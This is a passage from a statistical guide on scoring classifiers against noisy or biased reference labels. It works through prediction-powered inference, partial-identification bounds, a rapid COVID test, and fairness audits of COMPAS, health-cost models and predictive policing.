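### Combining many noisy labels with a few clean ones

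Evaluators usually have thousands of official labels and a few hundred trusted ones. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many noisy test cases are worth one perfectly labelled case, assuming that label errors are independent and occur at a known rate. They found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

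If label errors are purely random at a rate η and the system disagrees with a share q of the labels, its estimated true error rate is e = (q − η) ÷ (1 − 2η). Matching the precision of clean labels takes q(1 − q) ÷ [(1 − 2η)² × e(1 − e)] noisy cases for every clean one. With 10% of labels wrong, that is about 1.9 noisy cases for a system that errs on 20% of people, 4 for one that errs on 5%, and 15 for one that errs on 1%. Noisy labels are therefore good value for testing mediocre systems but a poor substitute for clean ones when the system is much more accurate than the record.

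The exchange rate also assumes that the evaluator knows η exactly. For the system that errs on 5% of people and disagrees with 14% of the labels, an evaluator who believes that 8% of labels are wrong would estimate an error rate of 7.1%, and one who believes 12% are wrong would estimate 2.6%. Adding more noisy labels reduces the random error in these estimates but not the error caused by using the wrong η.

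Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids this by using the clean labels to measure the error in the score directly. The evaluator scores the system against all the noisy labels, estimates from the re-checked people how far that score is from the true one on average, and adjusts it by that amount. The table shows the average result for accuracy (the share of people the system gets right) in the registry example, with 400 randomly chosen people re-checked.

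| | Independent errors | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the registry | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| True accuracy minus agreement, in the re-checked sample | +2.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Estimated accuracy | 93.5% | 92.1% |

Both estimates are correct, and the second adjustment lowers the estimate instead of raising it. PPI doesn't require the system's errors to be independent of the record's, because the re-checks compare the system with the truth, so the correction accounts for errors the two share. For sensitivity, the evaluator estimates the share of people who are cases and were flagged, then divides it by the estimated share who are cases. This estimate is much less certain because it depends on the few cases in the sample.

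Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. They also studied PPI++, which gives the noisy labels a weight chosen from the data. If the record is worthless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the clean labels alone. With yes-or-no labels and the best weight, PPI++ matches the most efficient estimator possible in this setting. The table applies their variance formulas to the prevalence in the registry example, treating the town as a sample from a larger population.

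| Method | 95% margin around the 10% prevalence |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates treated as exact | ±0.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from 400 re-checks | ±2.6 points |
| The 400 re-checks alone | ±2.9 points |
| PPI | ±2.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points |

The first row is the margin an evaluator would get by taking the re-checked error rates and forgetting that they are estimates. It is less than a third of the honest one. Rafe and Das give an approximate formula for the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate that shows where the rest comes from:

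[Var(P(listed)) + p² × Var(s₁) + (1 − p)² × Var(s₀)] ÷ (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

In the registry example, about 64% of the variance comes from the record's sensitivity, which was estimated from some 40 re-checked cases, and 27% comes from its specificity. Only 9% comes from the registry data, so collecting more of it would barely reduce the variance. Dividing by the index roughly doubles the variance for the registry, whose index is 0.69, and would multiply it by 11 for a record with an index of 0.3. For a weak record, the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one, a result that Fiedler credits to earlier work in epidemiology.

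For more complicated scores, the evaluator can get an interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and redoing the whole calculation each time. Every repetition has to redraw both the validation sample and the test data, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the error rates. Su also warns against guessing each person's correct label and scoring the system as if the guesses were right, since mistakes in the guesses carry over into the score. He estimates the score directly from all the available labels and reports a range.

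PPI is the better default when the re-checked people are a random sample of those the system was tested on; otherwise, Rogan–Gladen is safer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a test in which the share of positives in the clean sample differed from that in the test set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate's bias stayed below 0.007, while a method that learned to predict the true label from the noisy score was off by up to 0.14. An evaluator who re-checked 200 known cases and 200 known non-cases can therefore use the resulting error rates directly in the correction formulas, but would have to reweight the sample before using it for PPI.

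## Finding the range of scores the data allow

The correction formulas need independent errors, and prediction-powered inference needs re-checked records from the people the system was tested on. Sometimes an evaluator has neither. The record's error rates may come from an earlier study, nobody can re-check the unlisted people, and the system may well miss the same cases as the record. The evaluator can then calculate bounds, the lowest and highest true scores consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Econometricians call this approach partial identification.

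### Calculating the bounds

Obradović derives bounds for a test scored against an imperfect reference whose sensitivity and specificity are known. Applied to the registry example, with a record sensitivity of 70% and a record specificity of 99%, the argument has four steps:

1. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1,000 cases in the town. The registry therefore lists 700 cases, omits 300, and wrongly lists 90 healthy people.
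2. The system flags 564.5 of the 790 listed people. At best, all of them are cases. At worst, they include all 90 healthy people, which leaves 474.5 cases.
3. The system flags 685.5 of the 9,210 unlisted people. At best, they include all 300 omitted cases. At worst, they include none.
4. Listed and unlisted people are separate groups, so the result for one puts no limit on the other. Adding the two, the system finds between 474.5 and 864.5 of the 1,000 cases.

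True sensitivity is therefore between 47% and 86%. In general, with p for prevalence:

Lowest sensitivity = [max(0, P(flagged, listed) − P(healthy, listed)) + max(0, P(case, unlisted) − P(not flagged, unlisted))] ÷ p

Highest sensitivity = [min(P(flagged, listed), P(case, listed)) + min(P(flagged, unlisted), P(case, unlisted))] ÷ p

Obradović proves that these bounds are "sharp", meaning that every value between them fits the data. Only a further assumption or better data can narrow them.

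Specificity follows from sensitivity. The system flags 1,250 people in total, so each extra case among them means one false alarm fewer. If it finds 474.5 cases, it raises 775.5 false alarms among 9,000 healthy people, for a specificity of 91.4%. If it finds 864.5, specificity is 95.7%. All the possible pairs lie on one line:

Specificity = 0.861 + sensitivity ÷ 9

A sensitivity of 86% with a specificity of 91% is therefore impossible, although each figure is possible on its own. This matters when someone uses the system to estimate prevalence elsewhere. Suppose it flags 27.5% of people in the neighbouring town, where the true prevalence is 30%, and has the same sensitivity and specificity there. Calculating prevalence from the pairs on the line gives a range of 28% to 49%, while treating the sensitivity and specificity ranges as unrelated gives 24% to 54%.

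The bounds can also show whether the system is better than the record. The registry's specificity of 99% is higher than any the system could have, but its sensitivity of 70% falls inside the system's range, so either could be more sensitive. Obradović proves that a single study of this kind cannot show that a system beats its reference on both measures.

### Assuming that the two share mistakes

If the system and the record use the same evidence, the evaluator may be able to justify assuming that when the record is wrong about a person, the system is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it. Obradović calls this a "tendency to wrongly agree". The evaluator can assume it for people with the condition, for healthy people, or for both.

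The assumption means the system finds at most 150 of the 300 omitted cases. The table applies this assumption to the original system and to the shared-miss system, which finds only 30 of those cases.

| Assumption | Original system (true sensitivity 80%) | Shared-miss system (true sensitivity 66%) |
|---|---|---|
| None about shared errors | 47–86% | 54–93% |
| Tendency to wrongly agree on cases | 47–71% | 54–78% |
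| Independent errors | 80% | 90% |

Each of the stronger assumptions is right for one system and badly wrong for the other. The original system finds 80% of the omitted cases, so it has no tendency to wrongly agree with the registry, and the narrower range that assumes this tendency excludes its true score. Only the range in the first row is correct for both systems. Before using a narrower range, the evaluator therefore needs evidence other than the scores, such as finding that the system reads the same notes as the registry's staff.

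If we made the same assumption about healthy people, the system would flag at least 45 of the 90 wrongly listed as ill, and the original system's upper bound would fall to 67%. This assumption needs its own justification, because the system and the records could both miss untreated illness without wrongly flagging the same healthy people.

### A rapid COVID-19 test

Obradović's main application is the BinaxNOW antigen test. The assumption that PCR never gives a false positive is based on laboratory tests in which PCR did not mistake other viruses for COVID-19. The assumption that PCR finds 90% of infections is based on two earlier studies, one of which retested negative samples from people who later tested positive.

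In the authorisation study of 460 people with recent symptoms, PCR found 117 infections, so there were 130 in total and PCR missed 13. The antigen test detected 99 of the 117. It was also positive for five people with negative PCR results, who may have been infected or healthy. The antigen test therefore found between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections.

| People tested | Both positive | PCR only | Antigen only | Missed, against PCR | Missed, bounds |
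|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 with symptoms, authorisation study | 99 | 18 | 5 | 15.4% | 20.0–23.9% |
| 929 with symptoms, community site | 199 | 44 | 2 | 18.1% | 25.6–26.3% |
| 877 without symptoms, community site | 33 | 15 | 5 | 31.3% | 33.1–38.1% |

The authorisation study's often-quoted interim miss rate was 8.3%, which is a third to two-fifths of the miss rates its final data allow.

Both tests use swabs, usually from the same place, so if a swab picks up no virus from an infected person, both tests will probably miss the infection. Obradović therefore assumes that the tests tend to wrongly agree on infected people. This halves the range for people without symptoms but doesn't change it for the other two groups. In the authorisation study, for example, the assumption would let the antigen test detect at most 6.5 of the 13 infections that PCR missed, but it could have detected at most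 five of them anyway.

These ranges are narrow because PCR errors are few and all in one direction. The ranges leave out sampling error, which matters with only 117 positives. A 95% interval for sensitivity in that study would extend several points beyond each bound.

### Why rare conditions give wide ranges

In a simulation, Chavoshi and colleagues fixed a diagnostic model's true accuracy and calculated the range of scores it could receive against a language model's labels. The score is highest when the two models' errors overlap as much as their error rates allow, and lowest when they overlap as little as those rates allow.

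If a diagnostic model has 95% sensitivity and specificity, prevalence is 10%, and the labels have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the model's apparent sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. This was the widest range among the label qualities tested. When label specificity was below 95%, even the highest possible apparent sensitivity was below the true 95%. Raising label specificity from 90% to 100% narrowed the range by up to 24 percentage points, while the same improvement in label sensitivity narrowed it by at most 6.

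Label specificity matters more because, at 10% prevalence, a specificity of 95% produces 450 false positives among 10,000 people, alongside 900 true positives. The researchers also ran 5,000 random trials per setting, but they drew the model's errors and the labels' errors independently, so the trials don't show what happens when those errors are correlated.

An evaluator has only the apparent score and needs to work back to the true one. The table shows Obradović's formulas applied to the same diagnostic model and labels, in a case where the errors are independent but the evaluator doesn't know that.

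| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Range for true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 74–96% |
| 10% | 65% | 43–98% |
| 5% | 49% | 0–100% |

At 5% prevalence, the labels wrongly mark 475 healthy people as cases, and the model flags only about 451 of all the people labeled positive. All of them could be healthy, so the data are consistent with a model that finds no real cases. The possible range for specificity is much narrower, between 90% and 95%, because there are 9,500 healthy people to measure it on.

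### When the record's error rates are only roughly known

The bounds so far assume that the evaluator knows the record's error rates exactly. If a validation sample instead puts the registry's sensitivity between 66% and 74%, Obradović's method is to calculate the bounds for every value in that interval and take the lowest and highest results. With the registry's specificity fixed at 99%, the range for the system's sensitivity widens only slightly, from 47–86% to 45–87%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can use confidence intervals of about 97.5% for both the error rates and the bounds. An evaluator comparing groups needs separate error rates for each group, which give each group its own range.

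Sometimes the evaluator can only say that a source is at least so accurate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give bounds on prevalence for this case. If a source marks a share w of people as positive, and its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ prevalence ≤ w ÷ a

The registry lists 7.9% of the town's residents. If it includes at least 60% of true cases and has a specificity of at least 99%, the true prevalence is between 7.0% and 13.2%.

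If nothing is known about a source's accuracy, any prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the data, because the source's answers might be unrelated to the truth and would then look the same whatever the prevalence. Adding more sources doesn't help if their errors can be related in any way, and neither does assuming that true cases get at least as many positive answers as non-cases. In one paper's example, several language models labelled the same comments for toxicity, and using each model's own minimum accuracy roughly halved the range compared with counting votes. Evaluators should therefore store which source gave which answer.

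### Which of two systems is better

Ranking two systems can be easier than scoring either one. As the first section explained, uniform and independent label errors below 50% preserve the order on average, while errors that depend on the true class can reverse it. On average, each missed case adds a net 2s₁ − 1 disagreements with the record, where s₁ is record sensitivity, and each false alarm adds 2s₀ − 1, where s₀ is record specificity. If both rates are above 50%, a system that makes fewer errors of both kinds still scores higher. If one system misses more cases and the other raises more false alarms, their order can change.

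The Youden index avoids this problem. When errors are independent, a system's apparent index equals its true index multiplied by a constant that depends only on the record and the prevalence (0.85 for the registry), so both indices rank systems in the same order. In the first section, scoring against the registry reversed the order of two systems that made 650 and 700 mistakes. Their true indices are 0.75 and 0.57 and their apparent indices are 0.64 and 0.48, so the apparent index ranks them correctly. But the index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity, which may not suit the decision.

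Theorems about noisy labels are often weaker than they sound. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that a perfect classifier gets the highest accuracy against noisy labels if the errors depend only on the true class and each class is labelled correctly more often than it is given any other single label. They conclude that noisy labels are reliable for choosing between models. The registry meets the second condition, and a perfect system would agree with it on 96.1% of people.

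For two imperfect systems, the proof gives only an upper limit on each system's true error rate. To get the limit for this registry, subtract the system's agreement with the registry from a perfect system's agreement and divide by 0.4. The limit is 13% for the system with 650 mistakes and 11% for the one with 700. Their true error rates are 6.5% and 7%, so the limits are correct but rank the systems in the wrong order.

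Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, allow the chance of a label error to vary from person to person. The best classifier for the true labels is also the best for the recorded labels if each person's chance of error is below 50% and does not depend on their true class. If it does depend on their true class, this can fail for people whose status is uncertain. For example, a person with a 60% chance of having the condition has only a 42% chance of being in the registry, so the best guess about their health is "case" but the best guess about their registry status is "not listed". The same happens for everyone whose chance of having the condition is between 50% and 71%.

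Label errors can change the ranking of imperfect systems even when they don't change which classifier is best. Suppose that two districts have 5,000 people each, and that 40% of the labels are wrong in the first and none are wrong in the second. One system makes 300 mistakes, all in the first district, and another makes 100, all in the second. The first system disagrees with 2,060 labels and the second with 2,100, so the system with three times as many mistakes scores better. An evaluator who knows which districts have poor records can avoid this by scoring each district separately.

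### Finding the tipping point

In a tipping-point analysis, the evaluator starts from a conclusion and works out how inaccurate the record, or how large the overlap in errors, would have to be to overturn it. The evaluator then judges whether that level of error or overlap is plausible.

The US regulator required an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% for antigen tests. In the authorisation study, the verdict on BinaxNOW depends on how many infections PCR finds:

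- **Below 90%:** the antigen test fails, even if all five of its extra positives were infected.
- **Between 90% and about 94.5%:** it could pass or fail.
- **Above about 94.5%:** it passes, even if all five were healthy.

Obradović notes that most of the 34 datasets in one review suggest that PCR finds fewer than 90% of infections, which points towards failure, though sampling error could change the verdict. The claim that comparison with PCR overstates sensitivity is more robust. Without any assumption about shared errors, this claim holds in this study unless PCR finds more than about 95% of infections. If the two tests tend to wrongly agree, Obradović finds that it holds for any PCR sensitivity below 100%.

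In the registry example, suppose a hospital will buy the system only if it finds at least 75% of cases. If the system flags about 5% of the wrongly listed healthy people, it needs to find at least 63% of the 300 omitted cases. A system that reads doctors' notes can't do that, because 260 of the 300 never saw a doctor, but one that analyses a home blood test might. The evaluator can settle the question by tracing how the registry lost those cases, without knowing the system's exact sensitivity.

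The same method works for a ranking. The shared-miss system has 631 disagreements with the registry and the original system has 911, so the shared-miss system leads by 280. Correcting one wrong label can change the lead by two, because one system gains a correct answer and the other loses one. Correcting about 140 wrong labels could therefore erase the lead, if the two systems classify all of those people differently. The registry has 390 wrong labels, so the errors could reverse the ranking, and the original system is in fact more accurate. A lead of more than 780 would have held however the errors were distributed.

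*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) applies this thinking to a system that retrieves information about rare diseases. The researchers knew how the reference data could contaminate the test but not how often it had, so they could not use standard bounds for contaminated data, which require a known contamination rate. One control removed too much of the reference data and gave an accuracy of 5.2%, and the other removed too little and gave 24.4%. They report these figures as a sensitivity range, along with the contamination level at which each conclusion would fail.

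### The objection that wide ranges are useless

A range such as "between 47% and 86%" may be too wide to help a hospital choose a system. Obradović writes that researchers "may have to embrace the ambiguity", since a sharp range is as narrow as the data and the assumptions permit. In the registry example, the formula that gives a single figure overstates the shared-miss system's sensitivity by 24 points.

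The objection is strongest when the extremes are far-fetched. For the original system to have a sensitivity of 47%, it would have to flag every healthy person whom the registry wrongly lists and miss every case that the registry omits. An evaluator who has good evidence against that should use it, and report the narrower range next to the one without assumptions, so that readers can see how much the evidence narrows it. The evaluator should choose the assumption before seeing the range it produces, so that the choice doesn't depend on which range looks best.

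A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Under every possible pattern of shared errors, the original system would fail if the hospital needed a sensitivity of 90% and pass if it needed 40%.

Breaking down the width also shows where more evidence would help. In the registry example, the range is 39 points wide. The 300 omitted cases account for 30 of those points, and the 90 wrongly listed people account for the other 9. Re-checking every listed person would remove only the 9 points. To remove the other 30, the evaluator has to examine people the registry does not list and find out how many of the omitted cases the system flags.

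## Comparing groups that are recorded differently

Comparing a system's performance across groups requires the record's error rates in each group. Even if the record and the system each have the same error rates in two groups, the system's scores can differ when the condition is more common in one group than in the other. Measured against the registry in the first section, the same system had an apparent sensitivity of 71.5% where 10% of people had the condition and 36% where 1% did.

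Fairness evaluations mostly use three comparisons:

- **Equal selection rates** (demographic parity): the system flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates** (equalised odds): the system has the same sensitivity in each group and the same false positive rate, which is the share of non-cases that it flags.
- **Equal precision** (predictive parity): the same share of the flags in each group are true cases.

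An evaluator can check selection rates without any labels, but the other two comparisons depend on them.

### A fair system that looks unfair

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people and a prevalence of 10%, and the system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in both. The record has a specificity of 99% in both groups, but it lists 90% of the cases in group A and only 50% in group B. The system's errors are independent of the record's.

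| | True, both groups | Apparent, group A | Apparent, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Precision | 64% | 58.0% | 32.4% |

The system correctly flags 400 people in group B whom the record missed, compared with 80 in group A, and the evaluator counts all of them as false alarms. Recorded prevalence is 9.9% in group A and 5.9% in group B. An evaluator who trusts the record would probably conclude that the system flags group B too often.

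The correction formulas recover the true scores if the evaluator uses each group's own error rates. The record's sensitivity is 70% for the two groups combined. An evaluator who applies that figure to each group gets a corrected precision of 83% for group A and 45% for group B, which widens the false gap from 26 points to 37. The system's corrected sensitivity is 80% in both groups either way, because that formula uses only the record's specificity.

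### An unfair system that looks fair

A second system reads doctors' notes, and people in group B see doctors less often. In both groups, the system finds 80% of the cases that the record lists and 20% of those it omits. Because the record lists 90% of cases in group A and 50% in group B, the system's true sensitivity is 74% in A and 50% in B. Its false positive rate is 5% in both.

| Gap between groups A and B | Fair system | Unfair system |
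|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 0 points | 24 points |
| Apparent sensitivity | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Apparent precision | 25.6 | 18.3 |

On every measure that uses the record, the unfair system looks as fair as the other one or fairer. Correcting its scores makes the real gap disappear from the results. Even with exactly the right error rates for each group, the formula gives a sensitivity of 80.1% for group A and 80.6% for group B. The only visible sign of the gap is in the selection rates, as the system flags 11.9% of group A and 9.5% of group B. That difference could also mean that the condition is rarer in group B, and only re-checking unlisted people in both groups would show which explanation is right.

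### How much bias would overturn a verdict

When nobody can re-check the records, the evaluator can ask how much their accuracy would have to differ between groups to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this approach to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, and a lower false negative rate (the share of reoffenders it rated as low-risk). Critics replied that the tool had similar precision for both groups and was well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend regardless of race. Both sides measured reoffending by official records of new offences, which miss people who reoffend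 without being caught.

Fogliato and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions: there are no false arrests, and the record is complete for Black defendants. The unknown, α, is then the share of white defendants who reoffended without being caught, over and above any similar share among Black defendants. Let N be the share of white defendants with no recorded offence, and F the share whom the tool flagged as high-risk and who have no recorded offence. The true false positive rate then satisfies

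(F − α) ÷ (N − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ F ÷ (N − α)

At the lower end, the tool flagged every hidden reoffender, and at the upper end it flagged none. Similar formulas give ranges for the false negative rate and precision. The table applies the formulas with α at 12%, the value at which white and Black defendants would reoffend equally often, and a recorded reoffending rate of 39% for white defendants.

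| White defendants | Measured by recorded offences | Possible true value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4–29% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% |
| Precision | 59% | 59–94% |

The gap in error rates probably grows here once the reoffending rates are equal, whereas it should close if different reoffending rates caused it, as some commentators had suggested. If the tool flagged more than 23% of the hidden white reoffenders, white defendants' true false positive rate is lower than the measured one. If it flagged fewer than 52%, their true false negative rate is higher. Anywhere between those figures, both gaps with Black defendants are wider than ProPublica measured. The share flagged plausibly falls in that range, because the tool flagged 23% of white defendants recorded as non-reoffenders and 52% of those recorded as reoffenders.

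The critics' evidence is also fragile. A standard test finds no racial difference in COMPAS's calibration, but it would find one if there were 20 hidden white reoffenders who all scored 8 out of 10. If the hidden reoffenders were spread more evenly across scores, it would take 30.

Fogliato and colleagues also built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. The fault could be in the tool or in the arrest records. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped rearrest, beyond any share of Black reoffenders who did, the tool could be well calibrated for actual reoffending. Adjusting it to match the arrest records would then introduce a bias.

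Whether a 6.9% difference is plausible depends on the offence. The paper cites limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. For drug offences, it cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. An evaluator should therefore analyse each type of offence separately if the data allow.

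### Which fairness measures are most fragile

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended this analysis to other measures and other faults in the data. They reviewed 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods and judged which of three problems each had. The label was a proxy for the real target in 69% of the datasets, the data covered only a selected part of the population in 85%, and a separate policy of the organisation affected the outcome in 85%, as when a bank's interest rate changes a borrower's chance of repaying. Every dataset had at least one problem, and 61% had all three.

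The evaluator draws a causal diagram, then sets a limit on the size of the fault, such as "at most 5% of labels are wrong". Software searches for the largest gap between groups that is consistent with the data, the diagram and the limit. Fawkes and colleagues trained three kinds of simple model on each dataset to satisfy different fairness measures, then increased the limit and measured how quickly the largest possible gap grew.

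Equal selection rates were the least fragile measure and equal precision was the most fragile, with equal error rates in between. Equalised odds was more fragile than either error rate alone because it takes the worse of the two gaps. The worked example has the same order, with a false gap of 26 points in precision, 3 to 5 points in the error rates and none in the selection rates. But selection rates ignore the labels, so they can't show whether a system flags the right people, and their robustness is a poor reason to choose them.

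Several faults together are much worse than one. On census data about income, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing. The gap in error rates between groups could then be as large as the measure allows. This worst case does not show that the model was unfair, only that the data could not rule out unfairness.

Extra assumptions narrow the ranges, sometimes too much. When the researchers assumed that the chance of a wrong label depended only on a person's group and true outcome, the range for the COMPAS false negative rate shrank to a single number. The notes-reading system violates that assumption, and the single number would have been wrong. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so the evaluator can see which ones the result depends on.

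Much of this would be unnecessary if a test on the data could separate faults in the model from faults in the labels. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, includes such a test, which measures how strongly predictions respond to columns that stand in for group membership and how much disagreement with the labels remains. In simulations with only one fault, and with the columns to examine already specified, the test identified the cause correctly in all 144 cases. When the simulations included both faults, it split its verdicts between the two causes and identified neither.

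### Training on labels that are wrong for one group

A system that learns from a biased record can also become actually unfair. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data of seven datasets. They then scored the models on test data with unaltered labels. The table shows how many points lower sensitivity was for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged group.

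| Dataset and groups | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | How well other data reveal group (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1 | 9 | 40 | 0.998 |
| Income, by gender | 8 | 21 | 52 | 0.93 |
| COMPAS, by ethnicity | 17 | 21 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.68 |

Much of the difference comes from how easily a model can identify a person's group from the other data, which the last column gives as an AUC. An AUC of 1 means that the model can identify the group perfectly, and 0.5 means that it can only guess. When group is easy to identify, the model learns a separate rule for each group, and its rule for the mislabelled group reproduces the wrong labels. When group is hard to identify, the model has to use a single rule for both, which the other group's correct labels keep roughly right. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*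 (2025) reports the same pattern in medical images after its researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases.

Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data had less effect. The gap in sensitivity rose from 1 point to 6 for the X-rays and from 8 to 21 for income by gender, but it barely changed in most other cases. Adding more records from a badly recorded group may therefore not help much unless someone also checks the labels.

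Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels at random, which makes the damage easier to detect than usual. The positive labels that survive a random flip are a fair sample of the group's true cases, so an evaluator would find about the same gap in sensitivity with flipped test labels as with correct ones. Real records tend to miss particular kinds of people, such as those who see doctors least, and a model trained on those records may do worst on the people missing from the test.

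### The health-cost case

A well-known example of a biased label in healthcare is cost, which an algorithm audited by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019 used as a proxy for medical need. Its cost predictions showed no racial bias, but among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients, so they had to be sicker to get a referral.

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, tried two remedies on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They could not reproduce the commercial score exactly, so they built a similar one (rank correlation 0.82). The first remedy was to adjust this score so that two patients who differed only in race got the same predicted cost. This reduced the racial difference in chronic conditions only slightly, because the score still predicted cost.

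The second remedy predicts health instead of cost. The model treats health as a hidden quantity and estimates it from what eight measures have in common: cost, avoidable cost, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, and blood tests for diabetes, anaemia, kidney function and cholesterol. Black and white patients with the same resulting risk score had similar numbers of chronic conditions. The paper describes the unfairness as removed in its abstract but as minimised in its results section.

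The model also estimates how much each measure differs between groups at the same level of health. White patients cost 21.9% more than equally healthy Black patients (95% interval 18.7% to 25.2%). A note on the results table gives the opposite direction, but the direction in the text fits the original audit.

The reanalysis rests on several assumptions, and some are doubtful:

- **The eight measures are independent once health is known.** Cost and recorded chronic conditions both rise when a patient sees doctors more often, so the hidden quantity may partly be access to care.
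- **The measures do not all err in the same direction.** The model can detect that cost is out of line with the other seven. If every measure understates illness in Black patients, it will conclude that they are healthier.
- **Race should not affect the score.** The model assigns everyone the same race when it makes predictions. If Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same records, this hides some of their need.
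- **Relationships are linear and errors follow a bell curve**, which medical costs fit only after a transformation.

The check on the result is also weak. The researchers judged fairness by the count of chronic conditions. This is one of the eight measures that define health in their model, so a score built partly from that count should match it better. A convincing test would use a measure outside the model, such as later deaths or a medical examination of a random sample of patients from each group.

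### Crime records and who reports

Victims and witnesses make about 80% of reports to the police, according to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024), so crime figures depend on their willingness to report, which varies from place to place. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. One study in the review found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were less inclined to report, though a later analysis of US survey data found this only among men.

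Suppose that district A has 100 burglaries in a month and residents report 80% of them, while district B has 120 and residents report 40%. The police database shows 80 and 48. A model that predicts 80 and 48 gets a perfect score but directs patrols to district A, although B has more burglaries. A model that predicts the true figures is scored as wrong by 20 in A and 72 in B. The evaluation would select the first model, which has learned how much crime people report.

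In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey data on crime and reporting from Bogotá's districts to simulate predictive policing. Unequal reporting moved the predicted hotspots away from districts with high crime and low reporting and towards districts with high reporting. The simulation used only crimes that victims reported, so excluding arrest data does not solve the problem.

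Simulations can miss the effect altogether if they give every district the same reporting rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses one rate for all of Baltimore and lists this as a limitation. It also treats the police database as a complete record of crime.

Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to build crime reporting into their model. One part of their neural network estimates the true number of crimes in a neighbourhood from past crime and from phone data on people's movements. A second part estimates the reporting rate from census data such as poverty and unemployment. They train the network so that the product of the two estimates matches the number of reported crimes. Their forecast uses only the estimate of true crime.

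The model was tested on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. Gaps between minority and white residents were compared with those from the same network without the reporting part, for each combination of city, racial or ethnic group and fairness measure. The gaps shrank by more than 5% in 69% of combinations for property crime and 85% for violent crime. F1 scores fell in seven of eight comparisons, with the largest drop, from 0.543 to 0.444, for property crime in Minneapolis.

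The fall in F1 may not mean the forecasts got worse. As the researchers acknowledge, they scored the forecasts against reported crime, so correct warnings count as false alarms in neighbourhoods where few people report crime. The gain in fairness is also uncertain, because three of their four fairness measures use reported crime as the truth.

The estimates of true crime are also hard to check. Doubling the number of crimes and halving the reporting rate gives the same number of reports, so we can't separate the two using reports alone. The network separates them only because the researchers decided which data feed which part. If poverty both raises crime and lowers reporting, the network may assign some of poverty's effect to the wrong part.

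In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) have the more modest aim of finding places whose records look unusual. They divided Mexico City into 1,058 small areas and used more than 1.8 million records to describe each area by the hours, days and types of its recorded crimes. They then measured how much each area's profile differed from those of the 32 most similar areas. They flagged the most unusual 5%, or 53 areas, and 45 of these stayed on the list when they varied the number of comparison areas from 10 to 45.

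The five most unusual areas all had fewer recorded crimes than similar areas would suggest. One had 36, for example, where the method predicted 80. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues state that this is not direct evidence of underreporting, since land use or policing could explain it. Chance could also explain it, because the five areas had only 32 to 45 records each over about nine years, very few for a profile that includes 24 hourly shares. The method can also miss a problem that similar areas have in common, because it compares records only with other records.

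The list is still useful for deciding where to survey residents about crimes they did not report. In the burglary example, a survey that found the true reporting rates would let the evaluator calculate that district A's 80 reports represent 100 burglaries and district B's 48 represent 120. The survey has to be large in the places where few people report. If it could only put B's reporting rate between 30% and 50%, B could have had anywhere from 96 to 160 burglaries, and the evaluator still could not be sure that B had more than A.

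### When the group label is wrong or missing

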